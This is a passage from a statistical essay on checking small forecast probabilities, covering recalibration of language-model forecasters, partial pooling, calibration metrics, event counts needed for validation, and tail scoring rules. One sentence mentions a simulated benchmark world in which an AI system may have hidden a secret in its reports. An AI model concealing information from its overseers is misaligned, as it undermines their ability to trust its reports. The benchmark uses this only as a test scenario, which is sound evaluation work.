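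Averaging is one likely reason the slope helped once and hurt once. The first system combined ten separate runs for each question, while the second test seems to have corrected single runs. An average of several forecasts tends to lie closer to 50% than the individual forecasts do, so it needs a stronger correction away from 50%. Human forecasts fit this explanation. Alur and colleagues found that a slope of 1.72 was best for the median forecast of several superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

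The newer forecasts may also have needed no push toward the extremes. Yuan and colleagues had told the model that overconfidence would count against it. Pulling each forecast slightly toward the average for a group of related questions lowered the Brier score by 0.9%, which suggests that the forecasts had not been too cautious. Either way, the right slope depends on how a system produces its forecasts, and developers change that often.

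### Borrowing events from other questions

Using a single slope for every question pools all the questions, so common outcomes determine the correction for rare ones. Fitting a separate correction to each source of questions involves no pooling across sources, but a source with three events has too few to fit one. Two systems from 2026 use methods between these extremes.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) lists base rates for the dataset questions on ForecastBench, which differ widely between sources. The base rate is 58% for questions about share prices, 23% for whether armed conflict in a place will increase, and 1% for whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1%. For whether conflict will increase tenfold, it is zero to two decimal places.

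Murphy extends Platt scaling by adding a separate offset for each source to the shared intercept. The fit penalizes large offsets, so the curve for a source with little data stays close to the shared one. Preliminary tests with the language model Kimi K2.5 showed small gains in the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50. On questions without a crowd forecast, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.5 points and the version with offsets added 1.8. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in the study, Murphy found no overall gain distinguishable from chance.

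Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combine an existing forecast, for example from a prediction market, with forecasts from four language models. They estimate one set of weights from all the resolved questions and another from the questions of each source, then blend the two. The source's own weights count for

n / (n + 50)

of the blend, where n is the number of resolved questions from that source. On 4,974 questions from nine sources, the final forecast had a Brier score 3.35% lower than the existing forecast after its own recalibration. Most of this gain came from adding the language models. Letting the weights differ between sources contributed a smaller part.

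This rule's weakness for rare events is that n counts questions rather than events. At a base rate of 50%, 50 questions include about 25 events, enough to reasonably give the source's own estimate half the weight. At a base rate of 0.1%, a source with 1,000 questions has about one event, yet its own estimate gets 95% of the weight.

A better rule would use the number of events, since the log of a source's observed rate has a variance of about 1/events. If the true corrections for different sources vary around the shared one with variance τ² on the log scale, the best weight for a source's own estimate is

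τ² / (τ² + 1/events) = events / (events + 1/τ²)

Suppose sources typically differ from the shared correction by a factor of 1.65. Then τ is 0.5 and 1/τ² is 4, and the two rules give:

| Questions | Events | Weight when counting questions | Weight when counting events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 95% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 99.8% | 83% |

(The second rule is too cautious in the third row if the shared correction had predicted many events, since their absence is then informative.)

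Tiwari and colleagues' system also applies isotonic regression to the blended forecast once the outcomes of 150 earlier forecasts are known. If the lowest 30 of those 150 included no events, the regression would change a new forecast in that range to zero. By the rule of three, 30 forecasts with no events are consistent with a risk of up to 10%.

Partial pooling reduces random error by assuming that a system errs on rare questions roughly as it does on common ones. For a source with no events, the correction comes entirely from other sources. The assumption is easier to defend for an error in overall level than for an error in slope, because the effect of a small mistake in the slope grows as the forecast approaches zero.

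### Corrected forecasts below 1%

Alur and colleagues report that the best slope for their AIA Forecaster on the benchmark was 2.27, which improved the Brier score only modestly over 1.73. A slope of 2.27 changes a 20% forecast to 4.1%, while a slope of 1.73 changes it to 8.3%. For a 1% forecast, the results are 0.003% and 0.035%, a twelvefold difference. If questions in the middle of the range can barely distinguish the two slopes, the smallest probabilities therefore remain uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

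The benchmark scores cannot show which value is right, because nearly all of the improvement came from forecasts outside the tail. The largest gains were for forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. If a forecast of 20% is already correct, changing it to 8.3% adds 0.014 to its expected Brier score. If a forecast of 1% is correct, changing it to 0.035% adds only 0.00009. Even if every question on the benchmark had this 29-fold error, the increase in the Brier score would be less than 2% of the improvement Alur and colleagues measured.

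Murphy's system avoids such extreme values by restricting the forecasts it submits to between 2% and 98%. This rules out any test of raw forecasts below 1%, and it can also cause large relative errors. For a question with a true risk of 1 in 10,000, the lowest allowed forecast is 200 times too high, yet this adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score.

A steep slope corrects for hedging, but it may also distort forecasts near zero that aren't hedged. Alur and colleagues describe models that give 95% when the outcome is already certain, to allow for something unexpected. A model that hedges this way might give 5% or 1% for something practically impossible, and a steep slope would improve those forecasts. But a model may also give 1% because it has looked up a base rate of 1%, as it could for the chess ratings. After a slope of √3 is applied, a thousand such forecasts would add up to about 0.35 expected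 events, but about ten would occur.

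## Whether a test can show that a small probability is wrong

A thousand resolved chess questions would show that the overcorrected 1% forecasts are too low, because ten events would be very unlikely if those forecasts, which add up to 0.35, were right. Most disputes over small probabilities are harder to settle. The four views disagree mainly about cases in which almost no events have occurred yet, and testing their answers requires events in those same cases. The shortage of events therefore makes checking difficult as well as fitting. The measures that analysts use add to the difficulty.

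### Measures that barely react to small probabilities

Forecasting zero for every case in the 20,000-case example gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.1 percentage points. The Brier score is no more sensitive. If the true risk is 0.1% and a model states 0.2%, the expected score rises by 0.001², or one millionth. The score of either forecast varies by about 0.0002 from one set of 20,000 cases to the next, so scoring the two forecasts on different datasets would not reveal this difference. If both are scored on the same cases, most of that variation cancels, and the expected difference is about twice its standard error.

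Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, measured how strongly ECE depends on the base rate. They trained logistic regression on simulated data with a base rate of 50% or 1%, then tested it on 6,000 cases with the same base rate or a different one:

| Base rate in training | Base rate in testing | ECE | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0138 | 7% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.1097 | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0017 | 3% |
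| 1% | 2% | 0.0139 | 92% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0094 | 96% |

The model that put a 2% risk at 1% has about the same ECE as a well-calibrated model of a common outcome. The last column shows the paper's alternative, the test-based calibration error (TCE). It sorts the cases into bins and uses a binomial test to check whether each forecast probability is compatible with the outcomes in its bin. The TCE is the percentage of forecasts that the test rejects, so it has the same scale at every base rate.

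However, the test needs enough events. The 2% test set had about 120, where the model predicted 60. In the 20,000-case example, the bin sizes that Matsubara and colleagues use would be between 1,000 and 4,000 cases. A bin of 4,000 cases from the bottom of the ranking has no events, and at the usual 5% level the test would accept any forecast there up to about 0.09%, which is eight times the observed frequency in the lowest group. The top bin must combine the 100 highest-scoring cases with at least 900 from the middle group, for a frequency of about 1.5%. The test would then reject forecasts of both 12% and 0.32%, even if each were exactly right for its group.

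Another remedy is to calculate ECE only for high scores. Ullah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Labels in Extremes*, studied classifiers that choose a few labels for a document from thousands of candidates, nearly all of them irrelevant. For one model, ECE was 0.05 over all labels, which looks almost perfect, and 9.25 over the five labels it ranked highest. In the 20,000-case example, forecasts that are ten times too low have an ECE of 0.09 percentage points overall and 10.8 points among the 100 highest-scoring cases. This version finds large errors among high scores but leaves out the low ones.

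### Measured error when the forecasts are exactly right

A calibration measure can also show an error that does not exist. This is hard to demonstrate on real data, because nobody knows the true probability of a single case. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the problem by using simulated cases. One program generates companies that may default, another generates papers that a conference may accept, and a third generates reports in which an AI system may have hidden a secret. Each case becomes a short memo that reveals only some of the facts. Because the researchers know the program's rules, they can calculate the exact probability of the outcome given the memo.

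They used the first two worlds to test multicalibration error. This measure divides the cases by group (such as the company's industry) and by forecast, averages the gaps between outcome and forecast within each division, and takes the largest average. The true probabilities have zero error by definition, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size, shrinking as the samples grew. The estimate was positive because chance makes some gaps positive and others negative, and taking absolute values prevents them from canceling.

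The base rates there were 21% and 24%, so the outcomes were not rare. ECE also uses absolute values, and the 20,000-case example shows the effect. Suppose the three groups' observed frequencies are their true risks, and a forecaster states them exactly. On new sets of 20,000 cases, that forecaster's ECE would average 0.028 percentage points, more than a quarter of the base rate. Doubling the forecast for the lowest group would raise the average by 0.005 points, while ECE varies by about 0.013 points from one dataset to the next by chance.

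Exact probabilities also allow a better test, which requires no outcomes. Dai and colleagues score each forecast by its expected log loss minus the expected log loss of the true probability. In principle, the same method could test forecasts of a one-in-a-million risk in a simulated world without waiting for a million cases. Their scoring would need to change first, because it treats every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. A forecaster's accuracy in a simulated world is also only indirect evidence about its accuracy in the real one.

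### Why calibration on events alone means nothing

Because non-events far outnumber events, some researchers check calibration on the events separately. Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček (2026) did this in *EVEREST* for a model that forecasts solar flares from magnetic measurements. Their hardest task was to predict whether a strong flare would occur within 72 hours. The test set had 71,729 windows (short stretches of measurements), and a flare followed only 104 of them.

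The ECE was 0.0097 for windows without a flare, which the paper calls excellent, and 0.4236 for windows with one. Every window in the second group was followed by a flare, so the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, and the ECE is 100% minus the model's average forecast of 57.6%. The paper attributes the higher ECE to having few flare windows in each bin, but more flares would not lower it if the average forecast stayed the same.

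Like Wallace and Dahabreh's event-only Brier score, this measure penalizes a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who would have an ECE of 0.93 on the events in the 20,000-case example. Forecasting 100% for every case would give an ECE of zero on those events.

The two figures are useful only together. Averages of 57.6% over 104 windows and 0.97% over 71,625 windows give a total of about 755 expected flare windows, seven times the number observed. Žilinskas and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated because its overall ECE is 0.016, but forecasting zero for every window would give a lower ECE of 0.0015.

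The likely cause is the training loss, which reduces the weight of cases the model already gets right. In shorter training runs, ordinary log loss lowered the ECE from 0.011 to 0.0023. The alarms also became much worse, but possibly only because the lower probabilities rarely reached 10%, the lowest alarm threshold tried.

### How much evidence the data contain

The best possible test of a small probability compares two specific forecasts. Take a range of scores in which the true probabilities add up to m expected events, and a rival forecast that makes every probability r times too high. The difference in total log loss between the two is the log of the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favor the truth. Each event changes it by −ln r. Each non-event with a true probability of p adds ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − rp), or about (r − 1)p when p is small. If k events happen, the evidence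 for the truth is therefore about

m(r − 1) − k ln r

On average k equals m, so the expected evidence is

m(r − 1 − ln r)

This is the same expression as the saving from recalibration. Odds of 20 to 1 require evidence of ln 20, or 3.0. For a doubled forecast, r − 1 − ln r is 0.307, so it takes 3.0/0.307, or about 10 events. For a halved forecast it is 0.193, which means about 16 events. Here are the expected numbers of events for other errors:

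| Forecast wrong by a factor of | Events needed if too high | Events needed if too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 169 | 191 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 42 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

A forecast that is too high is easier to refute than one that is too low, because every non-event is evidence against it. In the last row, the forecast implies an average of 4.5 events when the true average is 0.45, and usually none happen.

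These are averages, and a single dataset can give weaker evidence. With 10 expected events, the evidence against a doubled forecast reaches 20 to 1 only about 58% of the time, and in about 8% of datasets the doubled forecast has the better log loss. Reaching 20 to 1 in nine datasets out of ten takes about 24 events for a doubled forecast and 48 for a halved one. An analyst who searches ten ranges of scores for the worst discrepancy should require stronger odds, perhaps 200 to 1. This raises the average number of events needed from 10 to about 17 for a doubled forecast, and from 16 to about 27 for a halved one.

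No other test can improve on these numbers. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, a likelihood-ratio test between two fully specified forecasts on the same data has the highest possible chance of detecting the error at a given rate of false alarms.

Standard tests can do worse. The Pearson chi-square test adds up squared gaps between observed and expected counts, and Ebrahim (2026), a master's thesis on the fit of logistic regression, explains that each group needs enough expected events and non-events. If a correct forecast expects 0.1 events in a group, a single event contributes 8.1 to the statistic, well above the 5% cutoff of 3.8 for one group. At least one event occurs 9.5% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is nearly double the intended 5%. If the forecast is ten times too high, the group will almost certainly have no events, and the test will not detect the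 error.

The events also have to lie in the range of scores that is in dispute. These are the typical odds from a second set of 20,000 cases, if the groups' observed frequencies are their true risks:

| Group, by score | Expected events | Against a doubled forecast | Against a halved forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 1.8 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Highest | 12 | 98 to 1 | 12 to 1 |

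(The odds in the last row use the exact formula, because 12% is not a small probability.)

The data are thus enough to show that a doubled forecast is wrong for the 100 highest-scoring cases, but they provide almost no evidence about a doubled forecast for the 18,000 lowest. They also cannot settle smaller disagreements. For example, Platt's softened targets raised the lowest group's probability by about 24%, and finding out whether that made it more or less accurate would take about 120 events in that group, or more than a million cases. Supporters of simple and flexible curves can therefore see the same test results and both keep their positions.

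Large errors are easier to detect. The solar-flare model predicted 7.3 times too many flare windows, and with 104 independent events the evidence against it would be overwhelming. But the windows are probably not independent. If a new window starts with each measurement, every 12 minutes, a single flare could account for up to 120 windows that start in the day before it. In the worst case, all 104 come from one flare, so m is 1. The expected evidence is then 4.3, which still gives odds of about 70 to 1 against the model's probabilities.

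### How many events clinical researchers ask for

Medical statisticians have worked out how many events it takes to check a risk model on new patients. They usually fit a Platt curve to the model's log odds and look at its slope, which should be 1. They also compare the observed number of events with the expected number. An old rule of thumb is that these checks need at least 100 events and 100 non-events.

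Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, tested that rule by simulation. One of their examples is a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, in a population where 22% of patients have it. With 100 events, the 95% interval for the slope had an average width of 0.46, so a perfectly calibrated model could easily appear to have a slope of 0.8. With 200 events the width was 0.33. They then calculated what more precise estimates would take:

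| Quantity | Target 95% interval | Events | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | ± 0.05 | 85 | 385 |
| Observed ÷ expected events | ± 10% | 302 | 1,379 |
| Calibration slope | ± 0.1 | 531 | 2,430 |

The ranking is much cheaper to check than the probabilities, which may be one reason why researchers report it more often.

Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give smaller numbers because they accept less precision. Estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.15 (a 95% interval of about ± 0.3) requires 40 to 280 events, depending on the AUC and the base rate. Estimating the overall level of the log odds that precisely requires 50 to 100. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 roughly doubles these requirements. At a base rate of 10%, the slope then requires 453 events if the AUC is 0.64 but 118 if it is 0.80, because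 a model that ranks well spreads its scores more widely, which makes the slope easier to estimate.

Both papers find that a given number of events goes further when the outcome is rarer, because there are more non-events for comparison. The gain soon levels off. With an AUC of 0.72 and a standard error of 0.1, the slope takes 282 events at a base rate of 30% and 198 at 10%. In Pavlou and colleagues' approximate formula, the number approaches

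1 / (2z² × SE²)

as the base rate falls toward zero. Here SE is the target standard error, and z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with a probability equal to the AUC. For an AUC of 0.72 this gives 147 events, however rare they are.

In the example with normally distributed scores, the AUC is 0.76 and 2z² is almost 1, so the formula for the number of events needed reduces to 1/SE². With 20 events, the standard error is 0.22, and a perfectly calibrated model could appear to have a slope anywhere from 0.56 to 1.44. Narrowing that interval to ± 0.1 takes about 380 events. Snell and colleagues found a similar number, at least 400 events, for a similar model with a typical risk of 5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, 400 events would require about 400,000 cases.

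Even a precise estimate of the calibration slope does not establish that the smallest probabilities are right, because a bend in the calibration curve at probabilities lower than those given to most of the events would hardly change the slope. Snell and colleagues expect that precise estimates across the whole range of risks would require even larger samples.

### Scoring rules built for small probabilities

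Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, warns that proper scoring rules such as log loss may give too little weight to the tail, because they average over all forecasts. A proper rule can give the tail more weight. For a forecast q and an outcome y, consider the loss

ln q + y/q

If the true probability is p, the expected loss for a forecast q is ln q + p/q, which is lowest when q equals p. A forecast of r times p adds ln r + 1/r − 1 to that minimum, whether p is one in ten or one in a million, so the rule measures only relative error.

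The drawback is noise. At a forecast of one in a million, a single event adds a million to the total loss. Here is how three rules respond in the 20,000-case example when every forecast is doubled:

| Rule | Penalty from lowest group | From middle group | From highest group | Total penalty ÷ its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.02% | 1% | 99% | 1.9 |
| Log loss | 9% | 26% | 65% | 2.1 |
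| ln q + y/q | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6 |

Of the three rules, log loss is the best at detecting the error. The rule designed for small probabilities is by far the worst, because 90% of its penalty comes from a group with two expected events.

Within a single group, the choice of rule hardly matters, because all three depend only on the number of events. The true probability gets a better Brier score than a doubled one unless the count is more than 1.5 times its expected value. For log loss the limit is 1.44 times, and for the third rule it is 1.39. A different rule changes how much each group counts toward the total. This can change the result of a comparison, as it did when Parulekar and Liu varied the penalty for underestimates, but it does not add any events to the lowest group.

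Nikolopoulos proposes a different kind of measure, meant for choosing an alarm threshold:

true positive rate / (α × false positive rate + 1 − α)

The true positive rate is the share of events that set off the alarm, the false positive rate is the share of non-events that do, and α represents how much the user minds false alarms. The base rate does not appear in the formula. In his simulations, the best threshold stayed stable as the probability of an event fell from 1% to one in a million, while the thresholds chosen using several common measures moved toward always or never raising the alarm.

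That stability is useful for someone who only needs an alarm. But like the AUC, the measure does not show whether the probabilities are on the wrong scale. With α at 0.9, the best alarm in the 20,000-case example covers the 100 highest-scoring cases and scores 5.8. If every probability were ten times too low, the best threshold would fall from 12% to 1.2%, and the score would still be 5.8. The score is also uncertain because it depends on only 20 events. The alarm catches 12 of them, a rate of 60% with a standard error of 11 percentage points.
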